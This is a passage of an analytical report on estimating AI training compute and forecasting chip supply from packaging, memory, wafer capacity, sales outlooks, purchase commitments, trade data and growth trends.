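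| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training compute | 3.0×10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chips | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

Part of the error probably came from estimating the model's size from its price. Nesov used what customers pay and Anthropic's likely profit margin to estimate the chip time behind each token, and then the number of parameters. He assumed that chips serving Claude run at 60–70% utilisation. If utilisation is only about 40%, the chips do less arithmetic for the same money, and the model must be smaller than he estimated.

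When developers scale the training data with the number of parameters, compute depends on the square of the model's size, so an error in size becomes a larger error in compute. If the size estimate is 1.44 times too high, the compute estimate is 2.1 times too high. Also assuming twice the actual number of tokens per parameter makes it 4.2 times too high, even though each assumption was reasonable on its own.

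Nesov chose his new numbers to fit the disclosure, so they don't confirm it. He also thinks Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guesses 3×10²⁶ for Fable 5.0. His original error of a factor of 4 would have been well within Epoch AI's "Likely" grade. Forecasters should worry more that the public estimates tended to be wrong in the same direction. Averaging many of them would not have helped, and a growth trend fitted to them would have been too high throughout.

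Anthropic's statement also calls for caution because it supports the company's argument that regulators should look at what models can do as well as the size of each run. Anthropic may also have had less reason to correct an estimate that was too low. But a false claim would be risky because European officials can demand the true figures, and McCandlish said that publishing the information hurt Anthropic's competitive position. The bound therefore deserves a lot of weight for Claude, but less for other developers, whose training data McCandlish can't see and whose methods he believes are less efficient than Anthropic's.

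### How much of a fleet one run uses

Starting from a developer's fleet can produce an even larger overestimate. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it had devoted all of them to one model for 90 days, at 35% of their 16-bit speed, the run would have reached:

1.2 million × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 7.78×10⁶ seconds × 0.35 ≈ 3.2×10²⁷ FLOP

That is more than thirty times the bound Kaplan disclosed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 37,000 H100e for the same 90 days, or 3% of the fleet. DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 chips were about 4% of DeepSeek's reported 50,000. The two shares are close, but they don't support a general rule. xAI, for example, trained Grok 3 on its Colossus cluster, which held a large part of the company's chips at the time.

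The cost of serving customers explains only part of the gap for Anthropic. The company's October 2026 filing gives that cost and its total compute bill, and Tom's Hardware used the two figures to estimate the remaining categories.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02B (44%) | $2.38B (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12B (5%) | $0.64B (7%) |
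| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20B (52%) | $5.93B (66%) |
| Total | $2.33B | $8.95B |

At 35% utilisation and $1.30 per H100e-hour, a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $104 million, less than 2% of the $5.93 billion. Ten such runs plus one of 3×10²⁶ FLOP would account for only 23%. The rest presumably went to experiments, models that Anthropic hadn't released and its own use of Claude, which may be large. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Those agents use chips without training anything. The filing doesn't separate these uses, and Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of compute.

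In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs for OpenAI's released models accounted for only a minority of that $5 billion.

Spending so much on experiments makes sense if it improves the algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year. If its research compute grew as much, progress would have doubled in speed (5^0.45 ≈ 2.1) even with no increase in labour. Faster progress reduces the compute that each final run needs to reach a given level of ability. The research budget can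 therefore grow while final runs shrink, and an analyst who scales the runs up with the budget would then overestimate their size.

A company's total compute spending can grow much faster than the compute used to train a typical released model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, an increase of about 90-fold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and most of the 2026 models took less than 10²⁶, so the training compute of a typical released model is unlikely to have grown more than tenfold.

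Outsiders are unlikely to get a full breakdown of a developer's compute soon. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic has published only a few figures on how it divides its compute. One is that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in a sample week in July 2026.

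The share that goes to a single run could also rise quickly. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of another model until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will take 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. Over 90 days, that would use about 560,000 H100e, almost half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The fleet has since grown, and the run would use 16–25% of the earlier rough range of 2.2 to 3.5 million H100e for the third quarter of 2026. Nesov had previously expected the run to take four times as much compute, 6×10²⁷ FLOP, but cut the figure after reading the disclosure.

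## Early signs of future chip output

The chips that Nvidia and Google will sell in early 2027 are already on production lines, and TSMC has probably ordered most of the equipment that will package chips for mid-2027. An analyst can therefore forecast output from its physical inputs, before there is revenue that can be divided by price to estimate the number of chips sold. Purchase orders, spending plans and trade figures also help, though many of them reflect the same purchases.

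### Counting components instead of chips

Epoch AI estimates what share of the world's advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced wafers goes into chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. For each input:

share of supply = chips made × input per chip ÷ world supply

Epoch AI estimates chip production from sales by moving each sale back by the time manufacturing takes. A chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory for a quarter's sales to the previous quarter and one-third to the same quarter. TSMC finishes the wafers about ten weeks before the sale, so Epoch AI assigns 77% of the wafers to the previous quarter and 23% to the same quarter.

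Unsold chips use the same inputs as sold ones, so Epoch AI counts them too. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Companies value inventory at production cost, which Epoch AI puts at $3,480 for an H200, so those chips would appear in Nvidia's accounts as only $2.4 billion. Dividing that by the selling price of about $25,600 would give 95,000 chips instead of 700,000. Nvidia also wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s in April 2025. Dividing that by production cost gives 600,000–700,000 chips, which matches independent reports.

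The amount of each input needed per chip depends on the chip's size and on waste. TSMC builds several packages on each packaging wafer, and with the mature version of CoWoS, 95–99% of them work. A failed package also ruins the die and memory inside it, so a low packaging yield increases the demand for dies, memory and packaging.

To estimate the world supply of 3-nanometre (3 nm) wafers, which the newest AI chips use, Epoch AI starts by dividing TSMC's revenue from them by a price per wafer. For the fourth quarter of 2025, that was $8.01 billion ÷ $20,000, or about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis counted 385,000 for TSMC, 4% fewer. Epoch AI then assumes that TSMC has 90% of world capacity, which gives a world supply of about 445,000. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year.

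Epoch AI estimates the world market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by dividing one supplier's revenue by that supplier's market share. Micron's HBM revenue reached nearly $2 billion in its quarter to August 2025. A share of 21% would imply a world market of about $9.5 billion, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter. Measuring memory in dollars can mislead when prices change. If memory prices doubled and the analyst still valued the memory in the designers' chips at the old price per gigabyte, the designers' apparent share of supply would halve.

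Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimated 192,000. The two differ more on Google's TPUs for 2025, with Epoch AI at 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan at 96,000, perhaps because the bank's figure covers everything Broadcom makes.

The HBM supply left over after subtracting the four designers' share can reveal untracked buyers. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the leftover was 36% of the world's HBM, or about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of US controls, and Samsung shipped them an estimated $1.3–1.7 billion worth in December alone. The leftover fell to 15% in the next quarter.

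### An upper limit from packaging capacity

Packaging capacity limits shipments two quarters ahead. In December 2026, for example, an analyst could calculate the maximum number of AI chips that could ship in TSMC's packages between April and June 2027 from the number of wafers TSMC can process and the number of chips on each.

Estimates of TSMC's future CoWoS capacity vary. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites TrendForce for a figure of more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) relays Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. In June, an analyst note described in 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* had raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 170,000 to only 180,000.

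The research firm DIGITIMES provides a way to estimate chips per wafer. According to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, it expects 26 million high-end accelerators to ship in 2027, 85.8% of them in TSMC's packages, and customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers:

26 million × 0.858 ÷ 2.165 million ≈ 10.3 chips per wafer

Some of those wafers will hold server processors rather than AI chips, so the 10.3 figure already allows for capacity that goes to other products. With an eight-week lag, two-thirds of the packaging for the second quarter's chips happens in the first quarter and one-third in the second. The table assumes capacity grows by the same number of wafers each month and that the 2026 and 2027 figures are year-end levels.

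| Wafers a month, end of 2026 | Wafers a month, end of 2027 | Wafers available | Most chips shipped, April–June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106,000 | 106,000 (no growth) | 318,000 | 3.3M |
| 106,000 | 180,000 | 374,000 | 3.8M |
| 106,000 | 227,000 | 409,000 | 4.2M |
| 130,000 | 227,000 | 463,000 | 4.8M |

These figures exclude chips packaged by other companies. The earlier estimates put Nvidia and Google together at about 2.6 million chips a quarter in the second half of 2026 or shortly before, so every row leaves room for growth.

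Packaging capacity is a good predictor of chip output only when packaging is the scarcest input. By Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used 98–99% of packaging capacity in the winter of 2024–25, so a forecast that assumed full use would have been almost exactly right. They used 83–86% in each of the next three quarters, when the same forecast would have been 16–20% too high.

The number of chips per wafer will also fall as packages grow. Chipmakers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimetres, the largest area a machine can print in one step. *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. Replacing every 5.5-reticle package with one of 9.5 would cut the number of chips per wafer by at least 42%, so doubling the number of wafers would yield at most about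 16% more chips. Each chip would contain more silicon, though, so computing power would grow faster than the number of chips.

### Which input is scarcest

Packaging limited chip output at the start of 2025, but TSMC quickly expanded packaging capacity, and memory became the scarcest input as newer chips used more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in the H100. The four designers' share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025. It reached 97% in the fourth quarter, although that figure depends heavily on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory.

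Processor wafers were much less of a constraint. The four designers used only about 10% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) argues that they could get more by outbidding makers of phone and computer chips. Epoch AI had earlier put the wafer share at about 12% and the packaging share above 90%. The revisions changed the shares by a few percentage points, but wafers still appeared to be much less of a constraint.

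Wafers have since become scarce too, because many leading AI chips moved to TSMC's 3 nm process around the same time. SemiAnalysis expected demand for that process to exceed TSMC's normal capacity in the second half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). SemiAnalysis estimated that AI-related chips would use just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

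Some wafers now used for other products could still go to AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for phones would be enough to make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, roughly a tenth of Nvidia's recent annual output. Shifting ordinary memory production to HBM is harder, because HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity for the same amount of memory.

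Memory looks like the scarcest input in late 2026. In August Nvidia said that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027. TrendForce reports that the shortage should last through 2028. In *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, techsoda (2026) also argues that the bottleneck has moved from packaging to memory, and reports early estimates that SK Hynix will supply 60–70% of the memory for Rubin. A production problem at SK Hynix could limit much of Nvidia's output even if TSMC met all its targets.

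However, the evidence is less clear than it was for 2025. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was trying to expand its supply of wafers, substrates (the boards beneath the packaged chips) and advanced packaging, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Nvidia had just signed large memory contracts, which may have made other inputs more urgent. Testing could also become a bottleneck. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

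### Expansions and lead times

Packaging capacity can grow faster than wafer production because TSMC can add equipment without building a new wafer factory. But packaging tools now take up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six. Tools that TSMC orders in December 2026 may not arrive until August 2027, too late to increase chip output in the first half of that year.

Wafer factories take years to build. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona factory and is installing equipment, but *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that volume production will start only in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC finishes a wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold and has to fly Arizona's wafers to Taiwan for packaging, so few of the factory's AI chips are likely to reach customers before the end of that year. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC is also converting equipment from its 5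 nm process to 3 nm. This adds 3 nm supply sooner than building a new factory.

Nvidia itself is paying for some of the growth. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and investments at SPIL, another packaging company.

| Input | Planned expansion | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC packaging | From about 106,000 to 227,000 wafers a month | 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
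| Packaging at ASE (including SPIL) and Amkor | 45,000 and 20,000 wafers a month | End of 2027 | 聯合新聞網 |
| Intel's rival packaging method | Equivalent of 15,000–20,000 wafers a month, then 40,000–45,000 | 2027, then 2028 | TecnoAndroid |
| 3 nm wafers, Arizona | Second factory starts production | Third quarter of 2027 | 张 |
| 3 nm wafers, Tainan | An additional factory starts production | First half of 2028 | 张 |
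| Substrates from Kinsus | Capacity for Nvidia grows more than 3.5-fold | Not stated | Hardwareluxx |

These dates suggest that the supply of 3 nm wafers could limit growth in 2027 even if packaging capacity doubles. Adding up the packaging rows would overstate the capacity available for AI chips, because ASE and Amkor will use much of their new capacity for server processors.

### Ranking the other signals

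The table ranks signals by how much they help forecast chip output over the next year. Supply signals rank above demand signals because supply is currently the limit. If chips became plentiful, cloud companies' spending plans and rental prices would move towards the top.

| Rank | Signal | How often | How far ahead | What it bounds | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capacity for packaging, memory and wafers | Irregularly | Two to four quarters | Chips that can be made | Estimates disagree; packages are getting larger |
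| 2 | Chipmakers' sales outlook | Quarterly | One quarter, occasionally a year | Their revenue | Often too low; includes price rises |
| 3 | Chipmakers' purchase commitments | Quarterly | One to two years | Components they can get | Higher prices and longer contracts look like more chips |
| 4 | TSMC's capex | Quarterly | One to three years | Future wafer and packaging capacity | Covers chips of every kind |
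| 5 | Chipmakers' inventories | Quarterly | One or two quarters | Chips and parts already made | Some stock may be impossible to sell |
| 6 | TSMC's revenue | Monthly | About one quarter | Wafers for all customers | Phones, prices and exchange rates |
| 7 | South Korean memory exports | Three times a month | About one quarter | Much of the world's memory supply | Mixes HBM with ordinary memory; measured in dollars |
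| 8 | Taiwanese server makers' sales | Monthly | A few weeks before installation | Servers delivered | Includes the price of the chips inside |
| 9 | Cloud companies' capex guidance | Quarterly | About a year | Spending by the largest buyers | Includes land and buildings |
| 10 | Chip rental prices | Daily or weekly | Very little for output | How scarce chips are now | Can rise because of high demand or late deliveries |
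| 11 | Contracted backlogs | Quarterly | Several years | Future cloud revenue | Long contracts; overlapping claims |

Sales outlooks were slightly too low in three recent cases. Nvidia forecast $54 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, and reported $57.0 billion, 6% more. A year later, it beat its outlook by 7%. TSMC's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was 3% above the midpoint of the forecast range given in Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

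Comparisons between quarters also need to account for their length. Nvidia's revenue outlook of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 is 12% above the previous quarter, but that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Revenue per week would grow by only 4%, or about 10% if Nvidia beats its outlook by 6% again.

### Purchase commitments and inventories

Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose 63% in the quarter to October 2025, according to Alpha Spread, and its quarterly revenue doubled over the following year. This is useful evidence, but it is only one episode, and an analyst could not have used the increase in commitments to predict how much revenue would grow.

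Commitments grew far more in 2026, from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Between July and October, Nvidia raised its revenue growth forecast for its 2028 financial year, which starts in early 2027, only from 70% to 75%. Most of the new commitments were for several years of memory supply, so they reflect prices and the length of contracts more than the number of chips in 2027.

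The schedule of Nvidia's commitments is more informative than their total. In August, $87 billion of them were for the 2028 financial year. By November, that had risen to $203 billion, Tom's Hardware reports. If Nvidia meets its current outlook and then grows by 75%, its revenue that year will be about $741 billion. At its expected gross margin of 72–73%, making those products would cost about $204 billion, close to the amount committed by November.

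The near match with $203 billion is partly luck, because Nvidia already owns some of the parts it will use and some of the purchases will go into chips sold a year later. Still, commitments had risen from less than half of the year's expected production cost to nearly all of it, which makes the growth forecast more believable than it was in August.

Commitments can also show a company taking supply from its rivals. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports TrendForce's finding that Nvidia reserved wafers, packaging and other materials early, while Google ran short of some components. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46% to 69% between 2024 and 2025, so an analyst who assumed that world output would grow as fast as Nvidia's purchases would have overestimated world output.

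Inventory is harder to interpret. Nvidia's inventory rose from $11 billion to $15 billion in the quarter to July 2025, and its revenue grew 22% in the next quarter. Inventory reached $32 billion in July 2026, and revenue then grew 20%. But revenue had already grown 18% in the quarter before that, so the inventory figures added little information beyond the existing trend. Inventory can also grow when chips can't be sold. Nvidia's stock of H20s and H200s grew partly because export rules stopped it from selling them.

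### Monthly figures from Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's listed companies publish their monthly revenue by the tenth of the following month. Analysts can therefore see October sales at TSMC and the server makers about a week before Nvidia reports results for its quarter ending in late October.

TSMC's monthly revenue figure covers every kind of chip, and its growth understates growth in AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue was 41% higher than a year earlier in US dollars, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue was 110% higher in a quarter that ended a month later. TSMC's quarterly reports are more useful because they separate out high-performance computing, which includes AI. That revenue grew 22% from the previous quarter, close to Nvidia's 21%, though one quarter isn't enough to show that the two usually grow at similar rates. Exchange rates also affect the monthly figures,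 which are in Taiwanese dollars. In that currency, TSMC's annual growth was 51% instead of 41%.

Sales at server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta are better for estimating current deliveries than for forecasting chip output, because the servers they sell already contain the chips. A change in accounting can also look like a change in volume. A server maker that buys the chips and resells them records their full price as revenue, but one that assembles servers using chips the customer supplies may record only its fee.

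South Korea publishes export figures for the first ten days of each month, the first twenty days and the whole month. Since HBM goes into a chip about eight weeks before the chip is sold, a rise in memory exports could precede a rise in chip sales by about a quarter. The lead would be longer if the buyer first stored the memory. Exports to Taiwan, where TSMC does its packaging, should be a cleaner signal than total exports. An analyst should remove price changes from either series, then test it against past chip shipments before giving it much weight.

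Data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* show why such a test is necessary. World imports in three trade categories that include AI servers, processors and parts fell by 10% in 2023, even though, according to Epoch AI, sales of AI computing power surged that year. These categories also include ordinary computer equipment, which probably hid the growth in AI. Imports then rose 58% in 2024, so the series picked up the boom too late to predict it.

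Trade figures for a single product category can be misleading. In July 2025, the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan in the main server category, while Taiwan recorded only $3.9 billion of exports to the United States. For all three categories combined, the United States recorded $12.9 billion and Taiwan $13.3 billion. The two countries had apparently classified the same goods differently, so a forecaster should follow the combined total.

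### Spending plans, backlogs and rental prices

TSMC's capital spending is the earliest sign of changes in supply. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC's annual spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. The shortage of 3 nm wafers in 2026 is consistent with that delay. TSMC has budgeted $60–64 billion for 2026, and analysts now forecast $75–90 billion for 2027, but much of the 2027 spending will not produce chips until 2028 or later.

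A company may also spend less than it budgets. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to reach even the bottom of its range, $60 billion, it must spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept the budget in October anyway. Spending below the range could mean that equipment was delayed, which would be an early warning about supply.

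Cloud companies' capex is a better guide to who will buy the chips than to how many there will be. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that the five largest should spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. That is a 63% increase, but these are a supplier's figures for its customers' spending, and they extend further ahead than most companies' own guidance. They also include buildings that may open late and equipment that has become more expensive. While chips are scarce, extra spending may simply raise prices.

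Backlogs are the easiest signal to misread because the contracts can run for many years. Nvidia CFO Colette Kress said on a call that the cloud industry's backlog was more than $2 trillion. Only 8% of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments, for example, falls due within a year. If the same share applied to the whole backlog, it would produce about $160 billion of cloud revenue in the next twelve months. Nvidia also announced that Amazon would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Spread evenly over eight quarters, that is 250,000 a quarter, or about 14% of Nvidia's estimated quarterly shipments in late 2026.

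Rental prices move quickly, but they measure scarcity rather than output. The high prices Anthropic paid for short-term capacity in 2026 are consistent with a shortage, but they couldn't make a factory planned for 2028 open sooner. Rental prices are probably more useful for spotting the end of a shortage. If these prices fell while chipmakers still reported large backlogs, buyers would have less reason to keep all their orders.

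### When several signals record one purchase

One data centre can raise almost every signal in the table. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $60 billion, of which Nvidia can receive $40 billion with its Vera Rubin systems. Suppose an AI developer signs a $60 billion contract to rent such a site:

- The cloud company adds $60 billion to its backlog and later $60 billion to its capex.
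- Nvidia records $40 billion of revenue.
- A server maker that resells Nvidia's systems records most of the same $40 billion.
- Nvidia commits about $11 billion to its suppliers, at a gross margin of 72–73%.

These entries add up to about $210 billion for one $60 billion project. TSMC's revenue and South Korean memory exports then count parts of the $11 billion again. Few analysts would add all of these together, but it is easy to treat them as separate pieces of evidence. For *n* signals with an average correlation of ρ between their errors:

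equivalent independent signals = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Six signals with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2 independent ones. Six rising signals would then justify barely more confidence than one.

Order backlogs can overstate demand during a shortage because customers order more than they need. A customer that needs 100,000 chips may double order, requesting 100,000 from each of two suppliers and planning to cancel whichever order arrives later. The suppliers' combined backlog is then 200,000 chips. If the customer expects to receive only 70% of any order, it may instead ask one supplier for 143,000. Suppliers discover the excess when the shortage eases and cancellations begin. Cisco, which makes network equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 after a boom in which its customers had placed duplicate orders.

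A modest amount of double ordering could account for the whole reported shortage of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said in August that customers' forecasts implied 100% growth in the coming year, but that supply would allow only 70%. If 15% of the forecast demand were duplicated or inflated, true demand would grow by 70% (2 × 0.85 = 1.7) and match supply. Nvidia now expects 75% growth, so a duplicated or inflated share of 12.5% would be enough to explain the shortage.

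This arithmetic doesn't show that customers are ordering too much. Nvidia says its chips are fully used in every cloud, and high rental prices support that. But customers' forecasts are weaker evidence than non-cancellable or prepaid orders. Over-ordering is also less of a problem for a forecast limited by supply, because cancelled orders reduce output only once they exceed the shortage.

### Why spending grows faster than chip numbers

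Memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its price therefore has a large effect on total spending:

growth in component spending = growth in chips × (1 + memory's share × rise in memory price)

Suppose the number of chips grows by 30% and memory prices rise by 50%. Spending grows by a factor of 1.30 × (1 + 0.63 × 0.50) = 1.71, so an analyst who assumed that the number of chips grew as fast as spending would estimate 71% growth instead of 30%. Spending also grows faster than the number of chips when each chip uses more memory, even if prices stay constant. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase.

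Higher costs eventually reach buyers. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that some customers had been told AI server prices would rise by more than 15%. If everything the cloud companies buy with their capex became 15% more expensive, the projected 63% rise in 2027 spending would buy only 41% more. But the prices of buildings and power equipment will move separately, so the correction should apply only to the share spent on servers.

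Nvidia's revenue also rises because it sells more equipment with each chip. Nvidia put its potential revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which includes more networking and processors. If Rubin's share of data-centre revenue goes from 15% in one year to 80% in the next, average revenue per gigawatt rises by 35%, so 75% more revenue supplies only about 30% more gigawatts. The increase in gigawatts may be larger, because customers who buy some of the equipment elsewhere pay Nvidia less than $40 billion per gigawatt. Computing power would also grow faster than electrical capacity.

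## Building a forecast from partial data

The estimates in the previous sections describe chips that companies have sold, installed or ordered. Turning them into a forecast takes five steps:

1. Choose a quantity that a named source will later publish.
2. Nowcast it, which means estimating its present value.
3. Pick methods that suit the forecast's horizon.
4. Combine their results.
5. List the events that would force a revision.

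The first step, defining the quantity to forecast, needs precise wording. "World AI compute at the end of 2026" is too vague because it could mean chips sold or chips running. Chipmakers will probably have sold 53 million H100e by then (a figure derived below), but only about 43 million would be running if installation takes a quarter. A better choice is total sales through 31 December 2026, as shown in the first version of Epoch AI's sales database that covers the whole quarter. The version matters because Epoch AI revises past quarters, as it did when it raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%.

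Some forecasts cover quantities that no source will ever confirm. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by 2026, and over 200 by 2030. Developers rarely publish training compute, so nobody can properly check that projection. Forecasts of Nvidia's quarterly revenue are the easiest to check, but revenue is a less direct measure of computing power.

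### Methods for each horizon

| Horizon | Main evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about a year | Orders, and capacity for packaging, memory and wafers | Mistaking higher prices for more chips |
| One to three years | Chip factories and data centres under construction | Late openings |
| Beyond three years | Trends, checked against physical and financial limits | A trend that has already changed |

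For the next year, most of the chips will come from factories that already exist, so the signals in the previous section matter most. After that, new factories and sites matter more. Epoch AI lists planned capacity of 1,676 MW at Meta's Hyperion campus in January 2028 and 2,263 MW at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin that May. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts OpenAI's Stargate sites above 9 GW by 2029, up from 0.3 GW in April 2026. An analyst should allow for construction delays, but these dates are at least tied to particular buildings. Few of the sites that will open in 2031 have a location yet, so forecasts for that year can rely only on trends and limits.

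### Choosing the trend window

In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the computing power sold each quarter since 2022. The slope gave growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October Epoch AI published a new fit that started in 2024 and gave 2.5 times. The doubling time follows from the annual growth factor *g*:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

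Growth of 3.3 times a year means doubling every seven months, while growth of 2.5 times a year means doubling every nine months. After five years, the faster trend gives four times as many chips per quarter as the slower one.

Most of the change came from the choice of time window. The table compares quarters in the January data. It includes only Nvidia and Google because Epoch AI's figures for other makers start in 2024.

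| Quarters compared | H100e sold, first quarter | H100e sold, second quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 and Q4 2023 | 0.09M | 0.53M | 5.9× |
| Q4 2023 and Q4 2024 | 0.53M | 1.52M | 2.9× |
| Q3 2024 and Q3 2025 | 1.02M | 3.17M | 3.1× |

Sales surged in 2023 because ChatGPT created sudden demand just as Nvidia launched the H100. Fitting the January data for all makers from the start of 2024 onward would have given growth of about 2.7 times a year, much closer to the October figure. The new quarters and revised estimates account for the remaining difference.

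The window of data used to estimate growth should start after the last change in what drives that growth, and an analyst should try several starting dates before relying on one. Leaving out 2023 is sensible for a two-year forecast, because a market can grow from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars only once. It is less clearly right for a ten-year forecast, because 2023 is also the only evidence of how large a surge can be.

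Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but there isn't enough data yet to tell. Epoch AI found some signs of slowing, but they were not statistically significant. Quarterly sales in the January data scatter by about 7% around the trend. With five quarters before a possible change and five after it, growth would have to fall by about 25%, say from 2.9 to 2.2 times a year, for a standard test to detect it. The true threshold is higher because a new chip generation raises sales for several quarters in a row, so the errors aren't independent.

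Epoch AI also suggests that the apparent slowing may be a lull between chip generations. Its data ended in July 2026, before Nvidia had recorded any Rubin sales. By the rough figures given earlier, Blackwell chips and TPUs came to about 5.8 million H100e in the following quarter, only 1.8 times what Nvidia and Google had sold a year before. Each of the estimated 330,000 Rubin chips would have to equal about 6.4 H100e to bring growth back to 2.5 times. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that Rubin would be about six times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits. If the ratio is similar at 8 bits, the slowdown had largely disappeared by October.

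### Projecting the world stock

The nowcast starts from Epoch AI's January table, which totals about 16.6 million H100e through September 2025 with a missing row for Amazon filled in. If sales kept growing 2.5 times a year from the last quarter's level, chipmakers sold another 4.9 million from October to December. Older chips and makers missing from the early data add a little more, so 22 million is a reasonable total for the end of 2025, slightly above Epoch AI's round figure of 20 million. Chipmakers sold about 14.6 million of the 22 million in 2025.

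If annual additions grow by a factor of *g*, then:

stock after two years = 22 million + 14.6 million × (*g* + *g*²)

| Growth in additions | Added in 2026 | Stock, end of 2026 | Added in 2027 | Stock, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0× a year | 29M | 51M | 58M | 110M |
| 2.5× a year | 37M | 59M | 91M | 150M |
| 3.3× a year | 48M | 70M | 159M | 230M |

The growth rate changes the result by a factor of 1.4 in the first year and 2.1 in the second. An error in the starting stock matters less over time. If the true stock at the end of 2025 was 20 million and additions that year were unchanged, the middle row would fall by 3% in the first year and just over 1% in the second.

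Epoch AI found that the stock grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which allows an early check of the projections. The middle row implies 2.7-fold growth, from 13.2 million to 35.9 million. Applying the measured rate to the same starting point gives 34.3 million, which is only 4% below the projection but means that sales in the first half of 2026 were about 11% lower than projected. The 34.3 million is a little more than the rough 30 million used in earlier sections, which started from a rounder base. This is a weak test of the growth rate, since even the top and bottom rows differ by only 8% at that date.

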